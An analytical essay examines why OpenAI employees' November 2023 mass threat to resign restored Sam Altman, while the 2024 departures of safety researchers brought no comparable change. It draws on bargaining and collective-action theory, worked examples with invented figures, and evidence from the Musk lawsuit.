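# Why safety-motivated resignations carry less leverage than mass staff threats in support of management

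## OpenAI's board, its staff and the two episodes

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In November 2023 the board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to resign unless the board brought him back, and within days it agreed to do so. During 2024 many of the researchers who worked on the dangers of advanced AI resigned, some of them publicly criticizing the company, and no comparable reversal followed.

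### A nonprofit in charge of a business

By 2019 OpenAI's directors had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and offer staff something like start-up equity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

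The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary through management rights, without a majority stake. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit owned a small company that was the general partner (the partner with authority to manage) of a limited partnership in which staff and outside investors held their stakes. The same company also managed the operating business one level further down. Microsoft owned 49% of that business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). The nonprofit, the employees and the other investors shared the remaining 51%. Aprill and colleagues infer from tax filings that the nonprofit's own portion came to half or less.

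OpenAI's directors owed their legal duty to its mission. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023, in testimony OpenAI has published, that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. A mission board is a board that, like OpenAI's, owes its legal duty to a stated public purpose and not only to shareholders.

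Neither investors nor the public could vote out OpenAI's directors. The directors chose their own successors, which is why Fried and Reiter, critics of this arrangement, call them "agents without principals". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, points out that the attorneys general of Delaware and California were the officials who could enforce the directors' duty on the public's behalf.

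On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were outsiders who held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The outsiders needed at least one insider for a majority against Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

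The board was almost certainly entitled to dismiss its chief executive. After Altman's return, the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the earlier directors had acted within their "broad discretion". The board's difficulty in November 2023 was practical, because the business it controlled could not run without its staff, who had interests of their own.

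Some of those interests were financial. Reports in the autumn of 2023 put the value of the for-profit arm at $80 billion to $90 billion, in connection with a planned sale of existing shares. Aprill and colleagues remark that the employees' protest letter might have meant more had the signatories not stood to cash in on that valuation. This doesn't show that money was what moved them. It does mean that the people on whom the board depended for its daily operations had accepted, on paper, that the mission outranked their stakes, while having a good deal to lose if the directors acted on that ranking. (OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the present arrangement, in which a renamed nonprofit still controls the business.)

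### What safety staff do, and how many there were

Safety staff are employees who work mainly on alignment, evaluation, preparedness or safety policy, rather than on building or selling products. Alignment means trying to make an AI system do what people intend. Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities, and preparedness means planning what the company and the world should do as such abilities arrive.

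The best-known group of this kind at OpenAI was the Superalignment team, which Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led from July 2023. Its subject was AI much smarter than people. The usual method for making a chatbot behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate the model's answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that they would not be able to do so reliably for systems far more capable than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and have many copies of it work on the harder problem. It gave itself four years. Because the plan depended on running many experiments, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

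In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Leike described the Superalignment team's work as "research on a problem that we don't have yet". In other words, none of OpenAI's current products depended on the result. According to Leike, OpenAI used to have one alignment team with two halves, one of which worked on the models of the day. After ChatGPT succeeded, other teams took over that work, and it grew into a project of "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds". The half that dealt with future systems became Superalignment.

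Safety research has some commercial value. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models came from people working on AGI safety. But by 2023, much larger teams elsewhere in the company had taken over the part of this work that improved the product, and they could have continued it even if the whole Superalignment team had resigned.

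OpenAI had few safety researchers on any count. Leike put the Superalignment team at about 20 people in July 2023 and expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about 25 remained when the company broke up the team in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people across OpenAI had been working on AGI safety. His figure may be too low, since Superalignment alone had about 25 people and there were safety researchers outside it. Thirty people would be about 4% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in November 2023, and twice as many would still be only about 8%.

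### November 2023 and the year after

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day. By that night three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had also resigned, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a short account of the five-day episode. The board appointed one interim chief executive that Friday and another on Sunday. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reversed the decision and stepped down, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal for Altman's return. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported the deal and the names of new directors in the early hours of Wednesday. The board conceded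 before any mass resignation took place, so it is not known how many of the 747 would have quit.

The departures of 2024 stretched over most of the year. William Saunders, a safety researcher, left early in the year, and Kokotajlo left in April (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in mid-May, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team within days. More researchers left over the summer, and by late August Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the original 30 or so remained. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left in October, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding that team too. Nobody had made these departures conditional on anything. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," Kokotajlo told Goldman. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

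### Exit, voice and leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two basic responses to a failing organisation, leaving it (exit) and trying to change it from within by argument, complaint or protest (voice). A safety-motivated resignation, meaning one that the leaver publicly attributes at least partly to worry about how the company handles AI risk, is mainly exit. Leavers may also use some voice, as Leike did when he wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but by then they are outsiders.

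Unlike a resignation, a threat to leave is conditional on the organisation refusing a demand. It is voice with exit held in reserve, and a concession can still keep the staff who make it. Someone who has already left can't offer the company anything for changing its mind, except perhaps to come back.

Leverage is the ability to change an organisation's decision by making the alternative worse for whoever decides. A researcher who persuades a colleague that a model needs more testing has influence, but has leverage only if refusing the tests would have bad consequences for the person in charge. Leverage also depends on who decides. In November 2023, a handful of directors made the decision, and they risked being left with a company that had no staff. In 2024, the decision lay mostly with management, which could reassign the remaining safety researchers and carry on.

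An outside option is what a person or group can get elsewhere if talks fail. A better outside option makes a threat to leave more believable. Most employees have one individually, since they could take another job, but the signatories of the November 2023 letter had one as a group. They wrote, as printed in The Guardian, that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", which Altman was to run.

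### Two claims to test

People often take these two episodes to show that staff at AI companies win when they defend the business and lose when they defend caution. That lesson rests on two separate claims, and one could be false even if the other is true.

The claim that the 2024 departures changed little needs a standard of comparison. A departure might have no effect on the company's leadership, product releases or fundraising, yet still change a contract term, a safety procedure or how much attention a legislator pays. The claim also depends on what would have happened had the same people stayed. If they were already losing arguments inside the company, they may have lost little influence by leaving, and the lack of visible change afterwards would be better evidence of their weak position before they left than of how well resignation works as a tactic.

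The other claim, that the decisive difference between the episodes was whether the staff wanted commerce or caution, is hard to establish because almost everything else differed too. The 2023 episode involved 747 people and ran from a Friday to a Tuesday, while the 2024 one involved around 14, on Kokotajlo's count to August, and ran for most of a year. In 2023 senior management was on the employees' side, and Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, worked for Altman's return and signed the letter. The 2024 leavers were at odds with management. The 2023 group also had a single demand and a joint offer of work. Any of these differences might explain the outcome regardless of what the staff wanted, and two cases aren't enough to separate them.

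It isn't clear that the episodes can be neatly separated by cause. Fried and Reiter think the board dismissed Altman at least partly out of concern for safety. WilmerHale, after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, found that the decision came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale had much more evidence, but it was working for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. The two accounts are closer than they look. Aprill and colleagues argue that directors who cannot get candid information from a chief executive cannot judge whether the organisation is serving its mission, so a dispute about candour may indirectly be a dispute about safety.

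OpenAI's staff did not divide neatly into a safety camp and a pro-Altman camp. The signatories of the November 2023 letter accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission and employees", so at least in what they wrote, they claimed the mission for their own side. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter demanding his return, and resigned six months later. By that Monday evening only 23 employees had not signed, fewer than the 30 or so whom Kokotajlo counted as working on AGI safety. Unless that count is well off, some of the safety staff were among those threatening to leave in support of Altman.

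Better evidence would have to come from cases that combine these features differently, such as a large group threatening to leave together on behalf of caution, or commercially minded staff leaving one at a time. If the large cautious group won, numbers and coordination would look like the better explanation. If it lost despite having the same numbers, somewhere else to work together and skills the company could not do without, the case for a built-in bias towards commerce would be much stronger.

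## What gives a threat to leave its force

An explanation of why threats to leave can work helps identify which differences between the two OpenAI episodes might matter. Economists and sociologists developed most of the ideas needed for one decades ago, in work on wage talks, riots and railways. Combined, these ideas give a rough condition for when a decision-maker will give in.

### Who leaves first

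Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, notes that exit and voice are not mutually exclusive. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how one affects the other. It opens with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. Hirschman thought this competition had weakened the pressure on the railways to improve. The customers who would have complained loudest switched to trucks, and the railway's managers could do without their business because they had public money.

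Hirschman argued that when an organisation's quality falls, the people who care most about it leave first, and they are also the most willing to put effort into complaining. Exit therefore weakens voice, his term for complaint from within. In an AI company, the researcher most worried about risk would resign early, leaving no one as likely to object at the next meeting. Hirschman thought that loyalty delays exit and so gives voice time to work. He also thought that voice carries more weight when management knows the speaker could leave.

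Resigning gives safety staff only a partial exit, a problem Hirschman saw with schools. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools. Similarly, someone who believes that a company's AI endangers everybody is just as exposed after resigning. So although caring a lot about safety makes people reach their limit sooner, it also makes leaving less attractive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether they still think that staying makes a difference.

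### When the decision-maker gives way

Schelling's account of coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence* is about war, but it also applies to milder harms such as resignations. The power to hurt works best "when held in reserve". The other side has to know what would satisfy the threatener, expect harm if it refuses, expect to avoid that harm if it complies, and prefer complying to suffering the harm.

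For a group of employees, this comes down to a simple inequality. The decision-maker yields when

p × L(n) > C

where p is the chance that the staff carry out the threat if refused, L(n) is the loss if n people go, and C is the cost of conceding. All three are the decision-maker's own estimates, so a bluff can succeed and a sincere threat can fail. C includes the effect on later disputes, since a board that gives in once can expect the next group to try. (The inequality leaves out persuasion. A board might also change its mind because 700 objections convince it that it made a mistake.)

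The condition takes for granted that a concession keeps the staff. If there is some chance q that they leave anyway, the decision-maker gains less by conceding, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × L(n) > C

A completed departure has no bargaining power. Once someone has left, p and q are both 1, so the left side is zero no matter how large L is.

A departure can still matter as a demonstration. Schelling observes that people often communicate the power to hurt by using some of it, and that the expectation of more harm is what gets results. A few resignations on the first day of a dispute might persuade a board that hundreds will follow, which raises p for everyone still there. But this requires a group that is still inside and a demand that, if met, would keep it from leaving. Researchers who resign one at a time, without conditions, provide neither the group nor the demand.

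### Whether they would really go

Employees who threaten to resign and are refused gain nothing by then resigning. Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats to do what someone would want to do anyway from threats to do what the person would rather avoid. A costly strike over a few cents an hour is the second kind. Once such a threat has failed, it no longer deters anything and both sides would like a way out of it, so an employer who understands this may simply wait.

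A good outside option largely solves the problem of making a threat to leave credible. If another company offers staff the same job at similar pay, alongside the same colleagues, then those who threaten to leave are only saying they will do what is already in their interest. Without such an offer, they need some way to bind themselves, and Schelling usually suggests publicly staking their reputation. Signing an open letter by name does this to a modest degree, because people who sign and then stay look foolish. Schelling also warns that any visible loophole weakens a commitment, and the word "may" in the November 2023 letter was one. On this theory, the Microsoft offer added more to the letter's credibility than the letter's wording did.

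Safety staff have an extra problem with credibility. In her own view, a researcher who resigns over risk is removing from the company someone who would have reduced that risk, so management may doubt that she will go. Her threat is most believable when she holds a fairly narrow set of beliefs: that her work does no good under present conditions, and that it would do some good if the company met the demand. By contrast, an employee who wants to keep building products under a particular chief executive can do so at the new company, and gives up little of what he cares about by moving.

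### How one signature leads to the next

A threat by 740 people has to start with one of them. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose downsides depend on how many others make them. Strikes were one of his examples, because striking is dangerous when few others join. He gave each person a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person will.

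Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins, then the person at 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but nobody joins the person who breaks the window.

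If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds averaging 25, and found that the number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly all 100 when the standard deviation rises from just below 12.2 to just above it.

An open letter with a visible count of names fits this model well. Management can punish a single signatory but can hardly punish most of the company, so each name makes signing safer for the next person. Leaving also becomes more appealing when most colleagues are going, because the job they leave behind is worth less. So p probably rises with n, which means n affects the condition both directly and through p.

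This doesn't mean that everyone who signs would resign. Signing is easier than resigning, and people's thresholds for it are lower. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and this applies to a nearly unanimous letter. Many signatories may have joined mainly because the others had, though strong shared interests are a more ordinary explanation. Macy and Evtushenko, who re-examined the threshold model, note that in most accounts, collective action succeeds when shared interests grow strong enough to overcome fear, the burden of taking part and the temptation to let others do the work. A count of signatures doesn't show whether strong shared interests or a lucky spread of thresholds produced it.

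Under this model, a small group has difficulty drawing in others. Even if all 30 or so of the AGI safety staff on Kokotajlo's count had signed a letter, their signatures alone would not have persuaded an engineer who would join only once a tenth of OpenAI had signed. Friendship helps somewhat. In one of Granovetter's calculations, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people join. If those 48 include 15 of the person's 20 friends, and friends count double, the perceived share rises to 52.5% and the person joins. A safety team could recruit its friends this way, but it would need many of them.

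### What departures do to those who stay

Removing only the person with a threshold of 0 from the original crowd also stops the chain. The other 99 have the same views as before, but none of them acts. If the people who would have been first to sign a protest have already resigned, the next protest may never begin.

This worry is more plausible than a general drift in opinion, at least for a firm of OpenAI's size. Suppose, with invented scores, that 30 safety staff rate their concern about the company's course at 9 out of 10, while the other 740 employees average 4. If 15 of the safety staff leave, the company's average falls from 4.19 to 4.10, which nobody would notice. But the company has lost half its safety team, and with it half of the people who were likely to raise an objection early.

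A respected colleague's resignation over safety could also lower the thresholds of some who remain, because they may conclude that matters are worse than they had thought. Theory alone can't show whether this effect is bigger than the loss of the first movers.

### What a firm loses when its people walk out

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. A firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer can only continue dealing with the whole firm or stop. A joint threat to resign puts the owner in roughly the customer's position, because the staff are offering to stay only as a group.

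Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 on learning a special cuisine and then provide a service worth 240 to the tycoon, who is the only possible customer. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three must agree before anyone benefits. An even split then gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the 100 spent on learning the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can replace the skipper and split the 240 between them. The chef then gets 120, so learning the cuisine is worthwhile.

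A yacht needs someone at the wheel, but if others aboard can steer, the skipper's only hold over them is owning the boat. Some safety work may be similar, in that a company needs it done but can find other people to do it. Or the company might consider the work unnecessary for anything it plans to sell in the next few years, in which case even a unique expert has little leverage.

Ownership matters less if the valuable asset is people. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access to a critical resource can be a better source of power than ownership. Chicago Booth, the business school where both taught, illustrates their thinking with the advertising group Saatchi & Saatchi. American fund managers with 30% of the shares used their ownership rights to force a decision. Managers at the firm who disagreed left, taking their skills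 and client relationships with them. The case is an anecdote, and it is better evidence of how much damage departures can do than of leverage, because the damage came after the decision and didn't prevent it.

Researchers at an AI company carry much of what they know in their heads, but most of them can't do their work without large computing clusters and the company's models, and the owners can lock them out of both. An offer from another employer weakens the owners' power only if that employer has comparable machines. This is one reason a job offer from a large technology company is worth more to a departing team than an offer of the same salaries from a start-up.

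Staff also tend to lose leverage as a company matures. Rajan argues in *The Corporation in Finance* that an entrepreneur first makes a business distinctive and later has to standardise it so that its people, including the founder, become replaceable. Outside financiers get control worth having only after that happens. Parts of one company can be at different stages. At OpenAI, the staff doing alignment work on current products had become replaceable by 2023.

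The loss L(n) probably rises faster than n, at least over most of its range. A company can cover for a few missing people by moving others across, and can replace a steady trickle as it goes. It can't do either if everyone leaves in the same week. Knowledge overlaps as well. Suppose three people know how to run a particular system, and it stops only if all three leave. If a tenth of the staff go at random, the chance of that is one in a thousand. If half go, it is one in eight. If 740 of 770 go, it is nearly nine in ten. Five times as many departures, from a tenth to a half, make the failure 125 times as likely. (The curve must flatten near the top, since once a business has stopped working the last few resignations add little.)

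Writing the loss as a function of n is at best an approximation, because the loss depends on who leaves. If only one person knows how to run the system, that person can stop it alone, and a few such people could outweigh several hundred who are easier to replace. Hart and Moore's chef has this kind of leverage. Safety staff have it only if they are irreplaceable for something the decision-maker wants soon. Being the only people who can complete a test required to sell a product would qualify, but unique insight into how to control machines smarter than people doesn't if the decision-maker is thinking about next quarter's release.

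### What the staff ask for

A demand is easier to back with a threat when everyone can see whether it has been met. Schelling advises attaching a threat to visible acts, because a vague limit gives both sides an excuse to decide that nobody has crossed it. It is much easier to see whether a chief executive is back in the job than whether a company is "taking safety seriously". If staff can't tell whether they have won, they may leave even after a real concession, or stay after an empty one. One remedy is to ask for something observable that stands in for the real aim, such as a release date, a published test result or a fixed share of computing power.

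Schelling notes that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it, though this defence is weaker when the act is easy to reverse. OpenAI's board had already dismissed Altman when the letter appeared, but directors can reverse a dismissal in an afternoon. A product release is harder to undo, because competitors will still know what the product could do after the company withdraws it.

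Someone facing a threat can also proceed in steps too small to trigger it. This is likely to be a serious problem for cautious staff. Management may cut a test period from six weeks to four and then to two. Resigning is all or nothing, so no single cut seems to justify it. Schelling's answer is to divide the threat as well, so that each small breach brings a small penalty. Employees might refuse one assignment or decline to sign one report. That seems more believable than a standing threat to resign if some undefined limit is crossed, though it also gives management time to find people who won't refuse.

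### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a firm has 770 employees and managers who care about money. A group of 15 specialists threatens to resign unless the firm slows its product releases by six months, which would cost $1 billion. They are determined, so the probability p that they leave is 0.9, and losing them would cost $100 million. The expected loss from refusing is therefore $90 million. Management refuses, and would refuse even if it were certain that all 15 would leave.

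Suppose that 740 employees threaten to leave unless the firm reverses one dismissal. Many of them are less committed, so the probability p that they carry out the threat is only 0.3. Losing them would cost $9 billion, which makes the expected loss $2.7 billion. Conceding would cost $500 million, through lost authority and a less accountable chief executive. Management therefore concedes, and would do so at any p above about 6%.

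Swapping the demands separates the effect of numbers from the effect of the cause.

| Who threatens, and over what | p | L(n) | p × L(n) | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 specialists, six-month slowdown | 0.9 | $100m | $90m | $1bn | Refuses |
| 740 staff, one dismissal reversed | 0.3 | $9bn | $2.7bn | $500m | Yields |
| 740 staff, six-month slowdown | 0.3 | $9bn | $2.7bn | $1bn | Yields |
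| 15 specialists, one dismissal reversed | 0.9 | $100m | $90m | $500m | Refuses |
| 15 specialists, test results published | 0.9 | $100m | $90m | $50m | Yields |

On these numbers, the large group wins whatever it asks for, while the small one wins only when it asks for something cheap. But if the slowdown cost $3 billion, the 740 would fail to win it too. And if the 15 specialists could halt the firm's main product, at a cost of $2 billion, the firm's expected loss from their threat would be $1.8 billion and they would win the slowdown. The accelerating curve makes little difference here. At the specialists' rate of about $6.7 million a head, losing 740 people would cost $4.9 billion, and the firm would still reverse the dismissal.

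### A board that cares about its mission

The choice facing a mission board like OpenAI's is better described by how well each outcome serves the mission than by dollars lost. Suppose the board scores each outcome from 0 to 100 on that basis, again using invented numbers. If the dismissal stands and the staff remain, the score is 60. If the chief executive returns, it is 40. If the whole team moves to a company the board doesn't control, it is 10, because the same people would go on building the same technology without the board's supervision.

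Conceding now takes away 20 points and losing the team takes away 50, so the board yields if p is above 0.4. It holds out at 0.3, which was more than enough to move the profit-minded managers. A mission makes directors somewhat harder to pressure in this way, but they still yield if p is high enough.

Where the staff would go matters more to this board than to the managers. Suppose the staff would scatter among dozens of employers, and the board scores this outcome at 45 because the work would slow down and no single company would inherit it. The board would then lose only 15 points, less than it would lose by conceding, so it should refuse even if every employee is sure to go. For managers who care about revenue, losing 740 people is a catastrophe wherever they end up. The board's decision therefore depends a good deal on what the directors believe would happen after a move. If they expected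 a single new employer to lose a year or two in confusion, they might score that outcome above 40 too, and refuse.

The 15 specialists have more leverage over such a board. Say their departure would take 10 points off the mission score, and a slowdown would take off 5 because less careful rivals would gain ground. At p = 0.9 the expected loss from refusing is 9 points, so the board grants the slowdown that the managers refused. Schelling makes a related point about the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs could frighten Londoners into changing their behaviour, but Churchill saw the same casualties as a cause of inefficiency. Similarly, a chief executive may see a resignation as a hiring problem even when a research lead sees it as a disaster.

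### Seven features to compare

The condition points to seven features that could differ between disputes. Some put cautious staff at a disadvantage because of the nature of caution, and others only because of how AI companies happen to have hired and organised people.

| Feature | What it affects | Connection with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | L, and also p through thresholds | Circumstance: safety teams are small, but other staff can share their concerns |
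| Simultaneity | L and p | Partly nature: risk often builds up gradually |
| Threat or accomplished exit | The gap between p and q | Mostly a choice, though leaving can harm the leaver's own cause |
| Shared destination | p, and L for a mission board | Circumstance: it depends on who is hiring |
| Who is targeted | Whose losses count | Circumstance: it depends on who holds the decision |
| How cheap and checkable the demand is | C and q | Cost partly by nature, checkability mostly by drafting |
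| Whether management joins | p and L | Circumstance, but a common one |

If safety-motivated threats to resign have a built-in disadvantage, it is most likely the cost of meeting their demands. A company that earns money by releasing products will usually lose some by delaying them, so a demand for real caution is expensive for anyone responsible for revenue. But the link between safety and cost is loose. Publishing a test report is cheap, and a delay costs less if competitors are delaying too. Commercial demands can also be ruinous, for instance if staff insist on a release that breaks the law.

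Simultaneity is harder to classify. A dismissal happens on a particular day and gives everybody the same reason to act at once. Worries about safety tend to grow over months, at a different rate in each person, so people are more likely to resign separately. But product launches also have dates, and a group could agree in advance to act together on one of them.

A small group can move to a new employer together more easily than a large one. Almost any large AI laboratory could hire 15 researchers at once, while very few employers could take 740. If safety staff don't have an employer to go to together, it may be because nobody has arranged one.

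Management's support for a threat to leave protects employees from retaliation, which lowers their thresholds for joining, and gives them someone to follow to a new employer. It can also strengthen the threat in negotiation. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks and can then truthfully tell the employer that they no longer have the power to call off a strike. Executives who encourage a staff revolt can make a similar claim to a board.

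Executives mostly answer for growth, and they may own part of the company. In industries that depend on human capital, Rajan and Zingales expect experienced managers either to become owners or to lose their jobs. The people whose departure would hurt the company most are then likely to hold a stake in it, and so have a reason to defend whatever raises its value. This makes managers more likely to support commercial goals, but not certain to. If a growth-minded board dismissed a cautious chief executive, the cautious side could have the support of the managers and much of the staff, and a single demand that is possible to check.

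## The November 2023 threat to leave OpenAI

Much of the detailed evidence about those five days comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission. The main figures gave depositions (sworn testimony before trial) in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. The case also made their emails and text messages public. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, warns that Musk's side picked the exhibits to support his claims. Many of the witnesses also had money or a reputation at stake.

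### From the dismissal to the letter

The four directors signed the papers dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November and told Murati, then chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. Staff were threatening to leave before anyone published a letter. According to GeekWire, Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

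Altman's side was also organising. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman ringing employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors did not resign. On Sunday Murati told one of them that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Shear appealed to the directors because he had taken the dangers of AI seriously, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

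*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". Murati's name came first on the letter, and Fortune (2023) cited a reporter's understanding that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it. Hundreds of people still chose to sign, but the letter was not a spontaneous protest from below, because the dismissed chief executive had a say in its timing and an investor may have had a say in its text.

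### What the signatories wrote, and how many there were

*OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023), The Information's page of headlines from that week, lists the news of Microsoft's plan to hire Altman at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday and the staff letter at 6:49 a.m. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes the letter's demands that all the current directors resign and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a technology executive, and Hurd was a former congressman who had served on OpenAI's board.

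People have quoted the letter as saying that staff "may" leave and that they "will", and it contains both words. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently, unless" the board met the demands. "May" left any individual room to stay, and "imminently" set no date, but the second statement made the threat firmer than "may" suggests by itself.

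The reported number of signatures rose through Monday. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a copy with 505 names and put the workforce at 700. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) described a copy with nearly 600. By the afternoon, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* then reported more than 730, and the count reached 747 by the end of the day. Field (2026) gives "more than 750".

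These numbers are consistent with one growing list. The figure of 700 employees seems to have been a rough early guess, so the first 505 signatures were probably about two-thirds of the staff rather than nearly three-quarters. The best final figure is 747, or 97% of the staff, because it comes with a time and an exact total. Field's number could include people who signed on Tuesday. Granovetter's chain reaction probably explains some of the jump from 505 to 747, but the first count was public before seven in the morning in San Francisco, and many of the later signatories may just have been asleep.

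### What made the threat believable

Microsoft had prepared a place for OpenAI's staff before the letter appeared. By Saturday evening its president, Brad Smith, had papers ready to file for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that taking in the OpenAI team would have cost roughly $25 billion. In texts to Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had priced the employees' equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, though it was surely spread very unevenly, and is nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

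Staff who moved to Microsoft would also have had the computers and models they needed. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Nadella testified that Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to use and commercialise OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products. They could therefore have carried on with much the same work, which few other employers could have made possible.

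Murati's signature mattered because she was the board's first choice to run the company. Without her support, the directors had almost no managers to carry out their decisions. Her signature also made it safer for others to sign, since she might otherwise have disciplined them.

Altman's dismissal put a pending share sale at risk, which weakened a financial reason to stay that would ordinarily have made employees' threat to resign less believable. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' units would have been worth $10 million or more each. But Thrive hadn't sent the money, and the South China Morning Post reported that the plan was in jeopardy unless Altman returned. If the board refused to reinstate him, employees stood to lose the sale whether they left or not, and Microsoft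 was offering to make up the loss.

### Whether they would have gone

Business Insider reported in December 2023 that most OpenAI employees did not really want to work for Microsoft and that their threat to do so was largely a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) repeats the explanation that staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and feared losing money. Best of AI, another summary of the same report, adds that Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal and that some doubted Microsoft would keep it. Microsoft's existing employees, who had been through layoffs and a salary freeze, were angry about the offer. All of this comes from one article based on a handful of current and former employees, who spoke after the threat had worked and no longer had to be carried out.

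Staff who did not want to join Microsoft did not necessarily want to stay at OpenAI under Shear either. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers resigned on the Friday without waiting for an offer. The Irish Times quoted an investor who said rivals were "crawling all over" the staff, and the chief executive of Salesforce publicly offered to match their pay. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to show public support for the team, saying it was very important that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk).

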